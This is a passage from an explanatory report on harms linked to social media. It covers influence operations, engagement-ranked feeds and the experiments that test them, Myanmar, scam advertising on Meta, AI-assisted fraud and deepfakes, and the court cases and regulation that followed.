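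The group also hacked people's accounts. During one call, Hanan opened the Telegram account of an adviser to William Ruto, a candidate for president of Kenya, and sent a businessman the message "11". The businessman later confirmed to reporters he had received it. Ruto won the election a few weeks later. Nobody has established who hired the group, and the hack doesn't prove that it could swing a vote. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) places the group in a wider trade that combines troll armies, cyber espionage and influencers.

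### Effects that opinion surveys miss

Some operations do not need to change anyone's opinion. A member of Team Jorge described intimidating opponents so that "nobody will go to the elections", and Hanan offered to disable the phones of police and army officers on election day. A campaign can also target one person, as accounts run with AIMS did with the businessman Vitaly Fishman, who won a defamation suit in the United States. A survey of a thousand voters would not detect either kind of harm.

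Fake accounts can also influence people who never see them, through politicians and journalists. DFRLab's *Mueller Report Roundup* (2019) reports that American political figures retweeted the IRA's posts. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the agency had affected candidates or the media. Such an effect would reach both exposed and unexposed people, so comparing the two groups would miss it.

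Distrust may be the largest of these effects. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have influenced Americans most by convincing them that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election. Inflated bot counts may have done similar damage. Gallwitz and Kreil cite research showing that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with its politics, so reports of large numbers of bots could make it easier to dismiss real opponents as fake. Better reporting could have reduced this harm even while the operations continued.

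### Willingness and effect

These cases are strong evidence that people will misuse whatever tools they have. A state-linked agency, a political consultancy and a secret firm all did so. Kim and colleagues add the case of a man in Florida, whom a court convicted over a social media campaign that posed as Clinton's and told people to vote from home. Doubts about effectiveness did not stop them. SCL's staff questioned the company's predictions, yet it discussed repeating Kogan's survey to gather more data for itself.

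The evidence of a large effect on voters is much weaker. The IRA's tweets probably changed few votes in 2016, and the effect of advertisements that discourage voting is still uncertain. Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles changed an election.

The IRA's effect was small, probably in part because its posts mostly reached committed Republicans. If so, more or better posts would have achieved little, but a system that could find undecided people and keep their attention might have achieved much more.

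## Did feeds built to maximise engagement cause the harms blamed on them?

Unlike a troll farm, which has to find an audience, a ranked feed already determines what most users of a platform see, so even a small effect on each user could add up to a large one. Critics have blamed feeds for political hatred, for radicalising viewers and, in Myanmar, for contributing to mass killing.

### How a feed ranks posts

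To rank a post, the system predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking it, commenting on it or resharing it. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + (chance of a reshare × weight of a reshare) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

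The weights can matter as much as the predictions. The table shows scores for two invented posts, first with every action worth one point, then with a comment worth ten and a reshare worth five.

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score, equal weights | Score, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a neighbour's puppy | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| A post calling the other party's voters traitors | 8% | 10% | 4% | 0.22 | 1.28 |

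The new weights put the insult well ahead, though users are no more likely to react to it than before. A much smaller change would also put it first. If likes and reshares stay at one point, a comment only has to be worth more than about 2.4. The formula also values an angry comment the same as a friendly one, unless the company trains the system to tell them apart.

A formula like this selects posts for the reactions they will get now, so it is not the planning system in Russell's argument.

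### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations among friends and family over articles and videos that people consumed passively. It called these conversations "meaningful social interactions". In 2021 The Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to report how many points each interaction added to a post's score: one for a like, five for a reshare without added text and 30 for a substantial comment. With those weights, the insult in the table would score 3.28 and the puppy 0.95.

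The newspaper also reported that Facebook's researchers had found that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's staff estimated that the share of their posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) quotes later memos from the documents that Frances Haugen leaked. According to one from December 2019, the system could spread a post because someone had commented that they hated it, and people posted ever more outrageous things to exploit this. The memo also reported that the company's measures of misinformation and hate improved in experiments that removed predictions of what users would share. These experiments are better evidence than staff opinion, but they measured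 what circulated on Facebook, not what anyone believed.

Another well-known internal figure is harder to interpret. According to a 2016 Facebook presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. Some of those people might have found the groups anyway. If the tools also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, they helped extremist groups to grow but did not favour them over other groups.

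### Myanmar

From August 2017, Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Facebook so dominated Myanmar's internet that UN investigators wrote that "Facebook is the Internet" there. The military spread hatred through posts on the platform, and Facebook's software helped determine how many people saw them. Investigators know much more about the military's role than about the software's.

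The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar examined the activity of 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. Its report *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) concludes that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military. They often shared administrators and internet addresses, and the same material sometimes appeared on several of them within minutes. Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* reports that investigators counted 10,485 items containing hate speech, and that some of the pages claimed to be about celebrities and popular culture. Facebook removed all 43 pages in August 2018, most of them for misrepresenting who ran them.

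Earlier, in March 2018, the chairman of a separate UN fact-finding mission, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's final report that September used the weaker word "significant" and called for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, later told Amnesty International that it had no information about how the algorithms worked and did not consider them. The mission's findings are therefore evidence about the posts on Facebook but not about how its algorithms ranked them.

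Facebook also paid for a review by the consultancy BSR, which kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) accepted that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but said that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". When it published the review, Facebook (2018) agreed that it had not done enough to prevent such use. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the review "anodyne" and disputed news reports that treated it as an admission of fault.

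Amnesty International went furthest, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted incitement and that the company had substantially contributed to the harm. Some of its evidence concerns stickers that Facebook released after a false rape accusation on the platform set off deadly riots in Mandalay in 2014. Users could attach the stickers to hateful posts as a call for peace, but campaigners noticed that the ranking system counted them as engagement and showed the posts to more people, as expected from its formula.

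Amnesty International also cites an internal investigation from 2020 into a video by U Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya preacher whom Facebook had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays a recommended video after the last one ends. Chaining made up 53% of the time people in Myanmar spent watching video on Facebook. The video seems to have depended on recommendations more than most, although a share of views is not directly comparable with a share of viewing time.

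Both examples are from Myanmar, but neither is from 2017. For that year, Amnesty International relies on posts that spread widely, witnesses' memories of their feeds and general statements about ranking in the leaked memos. Nobody has compared what people in Myanmar saw in 2017 with what an unranked feed would have shown them. Other failures also helped the hatred to spread. In mid-2014 Facebook had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, and with so little moderation an unranked feed would also have carried plenty of hate speech.

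Hate propaganda can increase killing even when no algorithm ranks it. Amnesty International cites a study of the Rwandan genocide that found 65–77% more killings in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred of the Tutsi. This makes it more plausible that the Myanmar military's Facebook campaign contributed to the violence, but also that much of the harm would have happened on any medium with such a large audience. Ranking very probably widened the campaign's reach, but the number of attacks it added is unknown. The soldiers were acting under orders, so ranking may have mainly affected public support for them.

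### Experiments on feeds

Elsewhere, researchers have changed people's feeds and measured the results. A feed could increase hostility if it shows people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see and those posts change how they feel. Different experiments have tested these two steps.

Milli and colleagues tested the first on Twitter in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then had the users rate all of them in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other side (0.24) than the recent ones. The political tweets in the ranked feed also made users feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

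Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (0.06) but liked the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). This counts against the view that feeds merely give people the politics they want. Asking people what they want is only a partial solution. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from tweets that users said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side remained about as common.

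Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether hostile posts change feelings. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which classed a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

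Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study can't show whether the effects lasted. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but there was no detectable difference in the final survey.

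One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw 23% more, yet feelings changed by similar amounts. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because they agreed with the participant's own politics. The similarity could also be due to chance, as the confidence intervals are wide. Neither change in exposure significantly affected time spent on X or rates of liking and reposting, so a platform might be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement.

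Unlike those two experiments, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a whole ranking system on people's attitudes. With Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election, the researchers studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They switched some to a feed with the newest posts first and left the rest on the normal feed. After up to three months, they found no significant effect on political attitudes or polarisation, though people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms.

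On both platforms, the chronological feed contained more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it also contained less uncivil language. These changes might have offset one another. In related experiments, researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and again found no change in attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Facebook's own staff had blamed reshares for spreading toxic material.

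Researchers also dispute whether Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a typical version of Facebook's normal feed. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, during the experiment. They estimated that these changes cut the share of untrustworthy news in people's feeds by about a quarter. If so, the normal feed carried less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the trial, and the finding that it carried less than the chronological feed may not hold at other times. The changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes, though probably not a large one, because untrustworthy news made up only a small part of most feeds.

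### Switching the algorithm on

Guess and colleagues could only test the effect of leaving an algorithmic feed that people had already used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both leaving an algorithmic feed and starting to use one, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand.

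Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching it on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

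To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues examined what each feed contained. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also showed more posts from political activists, while the share from news organisations was 11%, compared with 27% in the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. They would still see those activists' posts if they later went back to a chronological feed, which could explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little.

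This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not prove it. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default and may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Many had probably used the algorithmic feed in earlier years, so the experiment did not cleanly test first exposure. The researchers also relied on most participants to report whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. Still, the experiment undermines a common reading of the Meta result, because an algorithmic feed may have affected people even if leaving it produces no measured change.

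### YouTube and radicalisation

YouTube gained a reputation for leading viewers down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme recommendations, but later research summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. In one of these studies, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded what Americans watched in 2020 and found that the audience for extremist channels was largely people who already subscribed to such channels and held strong racial or gender resentments.

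Audits with automated accounts found somewhat worse results. Muhammad Haroon, Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues trained such accounts on partisan videos and had them follow YouTube's recommendations. As accounts trained on right-wing videos followed more recommendations, YouTube offered them problematic channels more often, although these remained a small share of the total. Because the accounts follow a path set by the researchers, while people can stop or choose something else, these audits show what YouTube offers more clearly than what people watch.

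This research suggests that by 2020 YouTube was mostly serving an existing demand for extreme videos rather than creating one. It is weaker evidence about the years when the rabbit-hole theory became popular, because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content. Even a subscriber to an extremist channel may have first found it through a recommendation years earlier. Gauthier and colleagues identified the same problem on X, where the algorithm might have introduced people to accounts they later chose to follow.

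### Why the results differ

The three experiments that measured attitudes after a period of use differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Platform | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm switched off | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | About seven weeks | Opinions moved when switched on; no effect on polarisation |
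| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | About two degrees on a 100-degree scale |

The longest experiment found no effect and the shortest found an effect on hostility, so length of exposure does not explain the pattern in any simple way. A survey taken the day after a week of altered posts may record a reaction that soon fades. All three experiments were short compared with the years people spend on these platforms, and would probably miss slow changes.

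The choice of alternative feed explains more of the difference between the studies' results. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, whereas switching on X's whole algorithm also brought in more entertainment and less news, which might have weakened any effect on hostility. Hostile posts may therefore increase polarisation even if the algorithm as a whole does not. X also attracts people interested in politics, and its owner can change what the algorithm promotes, so a conservative shift there in 2023 does not predict one on Instagram.

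None of these experiments could detect an effect that reaches everyone. Suppose ranking rewards angry posts, politicians respond by writing more of them, and this makes the whole public five degrees colder towards the other party. Suppose also that each user's own ranked feed adds one more degree. Moving some users to a chronological feed would reveal only the one-degree difference, because both groups would still be reading the same politicians' angry posts. What the European parties told Facebook is some evidence that politicians respond this way, but nobody has measured the effect on a whole society, which could be larger than any effect in the experiments or close to zero.

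### Selecting posts or changing people

Ranking clearly alters what people see, and on Twitter it selected angrier political posts than users said they wanted. The evidence that feeds also change people's attitudes and behaviour is weaker but no longer negligible. Hostile posts made people feel colder towards the other party, at least briefly, and X's algorithm changed some users' opinions and the accounts they chose to follow. These effects are much smaller than the damage to democracy that Russell described in *Human Compatible*, although experiments like these would miss some of the damage even if it were that large.

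Russell's explanation, that feeds learn to change people in order to make them more predictable, has not been tested on real platforms. The changes in these experiments could all be by-products of ranking posts by the reactions they get now, which is how Christiano understood Facebook's feed. On X, the change in opinions seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, as one would expect if conservative posts persuaded people who were already inclined to agree. To detect Russell's mechanism, researchers would need a platform's own records and would have to apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test of whether the system would have chosen differently if its choices could not change what users want.

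## Who profited, and how quickly were the harms corrected?

Leaked documents and court cases have revealed more about what companies earned and what managers knew than about how feeds affect people's minds. Platforms sold advertising, sometimes to fraudsters. Content farms, which publish cheap material in bulk to attract clicks, took a share of the advertising revenue, and criminals stole from people directly.

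### Scam advertising

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its money from advertising. In late 2024 its staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods, according to documents obtained by Reuters. Advertisements with clear signs of fraud, a narrower category, brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of them a day. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Reuters' 2025 reports.

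Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. Fraudsters who pay for advertisements with their own money have to take more from victims than they spend, so as a rough check, $7 billion in annual revenue would imply that victims lost at least that much each year. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) describes a consumer group's lawsuit that puts losses to scams that began on social media at $2.7 billion or more for 2021 to 2023, or about $900 million a year. Meta's estimate was therefore too high unless most losses went unreported or fell outside the United States.

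Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraud, and the company bans only those it considers at least 95% likely to be one. That threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). A company that had to refund the victims would probably choose a lower one. Since 2024, Meta has made suspects below the threshold pay more to win an advertising auction. This discourages fraud, but Meta also earns more from each scam advertisement it still sells. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly, which suggests that the policy lost Meta some money overall.

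Another system personalises advertisements, so people who click on one scam are likely to see more. This presumably began as a side effect rather than an attempt to find the most gullible users. It became a case of profiting from harm when staff described the problem and managers limited what staff could do about it. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. That was about 4% of the $3.5 billion or so that Meta was earning every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. Stone said it was not a hard limit.

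Meta's business in China shows that it could have reduced the fraud sooner. Chinese companies spent over $18 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people abroad, and Meta calculated that 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A Meta team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause, after what one document calls "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Keeping it at 9% instead of 19% would have cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly 1% of its revenue. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against such ads worldwide.

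According to Meta's figures in IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*, the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and wants verified advertisers to supply 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026. The removals cannot be compared with the 15 billion views a day, because users may see a single advertisement millions of times.

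### Content farms

In 2016, BuzzFeed News counted at least 140 websites about American politics run by people in the Macedonian town of Veles. Several of the owners said they did not care who won the presidential election. They had tried left-wing stories, but false or sensational ones for Trump supporters spread better on Facebook and earned more from advertising. The publishers kept whatever got the most clicks, so this result required no planning by Facebook's feed.

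Language models have since made the writing almost free. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 mostly AI-written sites by May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. Images are just as cheap. In 2024 the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that posted AI-made pictures. One picture had 40 million views. Some pages sent visitors to websites full of advertisements, and others tried to sell them products that did not exist. Facebook and X also pay some users according to how their posts perform, so a farm no longer needs a website to make money.

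The number of sites is a poor measure of how many people read them. If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right that attention is the scarce resource, most new content farms will fail, and the successful ones will mainly take readers and advertising money from other publishers. Those losses would harm newspapers even if nobody believed the farms' stories.

### Fraud with chatbots and deepfakes

Some of the advertisers on social media are criminals who also use language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. The scam worked as follows:

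1. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.
2. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram.
3. There, staff using ChatGPT and some automated replies pressed him to complete a series of "tasks", such as paying a hotel deposit, each costing more than the last.
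4. Finally they invented fees to extract one large payment, which they called the "kill", and blocked him.

OpenAI banned the accounts. The scammers' own messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify this. Romance scams are much older than AI, and people still did much of the work. ChatGPT mainly helped with writing, administration and translation between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements, which use an older and narrower technology than ChatGPT, were a key reason the scam attracted victims.

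Unlike that operation, the theft from the engineering firm Arup needed only one victim. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

A realistic fake overcame the Arup employee's doubts, whereas crude fakes may be enough for people who already want to believe them, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argued. A company can guard against this kind of fraud by having staff call back on a known number before making a large payment. Arup lost its own money, so it had a strong reason to improve its checks.

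### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes became a business within a few years. In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer offered a $50 app, DeepNude, that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. He withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but copies kept circulating. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which he said had received 200 million visits in six months. The publication Indicator examined 85 such sites in 2025 and estimated that together they might earn up to $36 million a year.

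This sum is tiny compared with Meta's estimated income from scams, though revenue doesn't measure how much victims suffer. Most of the 85 sites used services from Amazon or Cloudflare, which could have dropped them at almost no cost. Profit therefore cannot be the only reason companies are slow to act. Perhaps nobody was checking, or the victims had too little power to make the companies check.

### From first harm to remedy

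The table gives approximate dates for three harms on Meta's platforms.

| Harm | Had begun by | Company knew by | Public knew by | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting of Facebook data for political targeting | 2014 | December 2015 | March 2018 | Facebook ended apps' access to friends' data in 2015; first large US penalty in 2019 |
| Harm to teenagers from Instagram | Mid-2010s | 2019 | September 2021 | Time limits and other changes agreed in August 2026 |
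| Scam advertising | 2022 | 2022 | November 2025 | Partial: higher prices for suspects from 2024 |

The dates in the first two columns are the latest possible, since staff may have noticed a problem before they wrote it down. The "Public knew" dates are judgements. The Guardian reported on Cambridge Analytica's data in December 2015, but few people paid attention until 2018, and many users had seen scam advertisements long before Reuters published Meta's estimates. These are also notorious cases. Harms that a company fixed in a week seldom lead to leaks or lawsuits, so the table cannot show how long correction usually takes.

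In the Cambridge Analytica case, Facebook stopped the collection before the scandal broke, but the data had already left the company, and finding out where it had gone took longer. Mint's *43 million ‘willful violations’* reports that a New Mexico judge found Facebook's internal inquiry after 2018 deliberately ineffective and found that senior executives had pressed staff to keep its costs down. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading. In October, about 12 years after the harvesting, the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, which Meta says it will appeal. The case concerned what Facebook told its users, not whether Cambridge Analytica's profiles had changed anyone's vote.

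### The trials over addictive design

Courts also brought about the changes for teenagers. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, said that years of compulsive use had given her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies have appealed.

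In August, 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, and four of them presented the case. The trial ended after five days when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to 48 states and several territories. According to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*, the settlement limits users under 18 to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend, and blocks most features from midnight to 6am. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, but personalised recommendations remain the default.

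Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, thinks this does not solve the main problem. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he compares it to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day.

Neither outcome settles the scientific question, because the jury in Los Angeles decided what had happened to one woman and Meta settled in Oakland without admitting wrongdoing. Meta's lawyers had argued that psychiatry's main diagnostic manual does not recognise social media addiction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). That is a weak defence on the facts, since people can suffer from a habit before psychiatrists agree on a name for it. Outlook India's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement Explained* quotes an internal Instagram document shown at the trial: "Teens have an addict's narrative about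 use." The document is evidence of what the company had heard from its users, but not of how many became ill.

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with two teenagers in November 2026, shortly before a second Los Angeles trial. The other companies had already done the same. The next such trials should start in March 2027, according to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026).

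The next table compares these sums with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

| Payment by Meta | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Its part of the Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 0.002% |
| New Mexico child safety case | $942 million | 0.5% |
| Guaranteed part of the 48-state settlement, per year for ten years | $1.27 billion | 0.6% |
| New Mexico privacy case | $25 billion | 12.4% |

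Meta's share price did not track the size of the penalties. Its shares fell more than 7% the day after the Los Angeles verdict, according to Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026), but were up 2% just after the much larger $25 billion order, according to Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors may expect the larger penalty to shrink on appeal, and may have seen the smaller one as a sign of what thousands of similar lawsuits could cost.

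If only one company limits teenagers' use, it may lose them to a rival. About $5 billion of the settlement payment therefore depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, which gives the states a reason to pursue those agreements.

### Regulators and legislators

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. That is more than it reportedly earned in a year from plainly fraudulent advertisements, so a fine of that size would make tolerating them unprofitable.

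Actual fines have been much smaller. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by December 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but had fined only three companies: the online shops AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and X (€120 million). Critics call the Commission hesitant. It answers that its decisions have to withstand legal challenges and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

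The European Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024 and reached a preliminary finding on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. It said that Meta had not properly assessed the risk, including from AI-made advertisements that impersonate public figures, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Meta rejects the finding and can contest it before a final decision. Even simple repairs take time. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found fault with Meta's process for reporting illegal content, which took 11 to 20 clicks. Meta promised in November 2026 to reduce this to two and has four months to do it, according to DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

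US states acted on deepfakes before the federal government did. In 2019, Virginia extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to cover them. The federal Take It Down Act followed in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. That requirement took effect more than eight years after the first deepfake videos appeared.

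In 2019 Texas banned certain deepfakes of candidates in the period shortly before an election, and by the end of 2025 more than half the states had some law on political deepfakes. These laws are harder to defend in court because they restrict political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one of which required large platforms to block deceptive election material.

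The US government has also closed offices that tracked foreign influence operations. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which had lost its funding the previous December. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the office had helped to censor Americans, and those who agree with him see the closure as correcting a mistake. Whether or not he is right about censorship, the government now has fewer people looking for foreign campaigns and will probably find fewer of them.

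### Did society learn by trial and error?

Optimists can point out that each harm in the timeline eventually led to some remedy, and that legislators reacted faster to deepfakes than to social media feeds. Texas acted before deepfakes had visibly affected any American election. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt to AI in much this way. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) argues that regulators can save time and avoid mistakes by reusing what they learned from social media, such as independent audits and access for researchers.

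The opposing argument is that trial and error works only when people can see a harm, survive it and undo it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for risks to humanity's existence, because there would be no chance to learn from a mistake. Shah and colleagues take a similar view of severe harms from powerful AI.

Scam advertising suggests that even those conditions are not enough. Victims notice that their money has gone, each loss is limited, and a platform can remove an advertiser in seconds. Meta still let the problem continue for years after its staff had measured it. Unlike Arup, which lost its own money, Meta collected advertising revenue while other people lost theirs. Regulators can change who bears the losses. Since October 2024, Britain has made banks refund many victims of payment scams, which gives banks a strong reason to stop suspicious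 transfers but leaves the platforms' incentives unchanged.

Companies can also make a harm less visible. The consumer lawsuit that Lennett describes alleges that when Japanese regulators began searching Meta's public ad library for scams, the company removed fraudulent ads from the library, then used the same tactic in other countries. If this is true, the tactic reduced the number of scam ads regulators found more than the number users saw.

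The disagreement is therefore largely about whether powerful AI will spread slowly enough for courts and regulators to keep up, as optimists expect. The first substantial outside remedy came about seven years after the company learned of the harm in the Instagram case, and about four years after in the Cambridge Analytica case. Such delays are tolerable when a harm grows slowly and stays reversible, but much too long when it spreads within months.

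### What AI companies earn from, and what they do about misuse

AI companies would have the same motive for delay if they depended on advertising. Appel wrote in December 2024 that the leading ones had leaned towards subscriptions, but this has since become less true. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the advertisements they see. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in the app. Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising.

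Subscriptions give a company less reason to prolong conversations than advertising does. The company wants subscribers to renew, but it earns nothing extra when someone on a fixed monthly fee talks to its chatbot for four hours a day, and it has to pay for the computing.

The companies also differ in how much revenue they lose by removing criminals. OpenAI loses only some fees when it bans a scam network, whereas the four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing it $67 million a month. OpenAI's smaller loss may help explain why it bans such accounts and publishes reports about them, although the reports are also good publicity.

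Outsiders would find it hard to tell if that changed. Appel points out that people can see when a platform deletes a post, but a chatbot's safeguards usually act before the user sees anything, often unnoticed. Conversations are also private, so regulators can't search them the way Japan's regulator searched Meta's advertisements.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which severe risks the company measures before releasing a model and what safeguards they require. The first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting autonomously. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would instead deal with that risk by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

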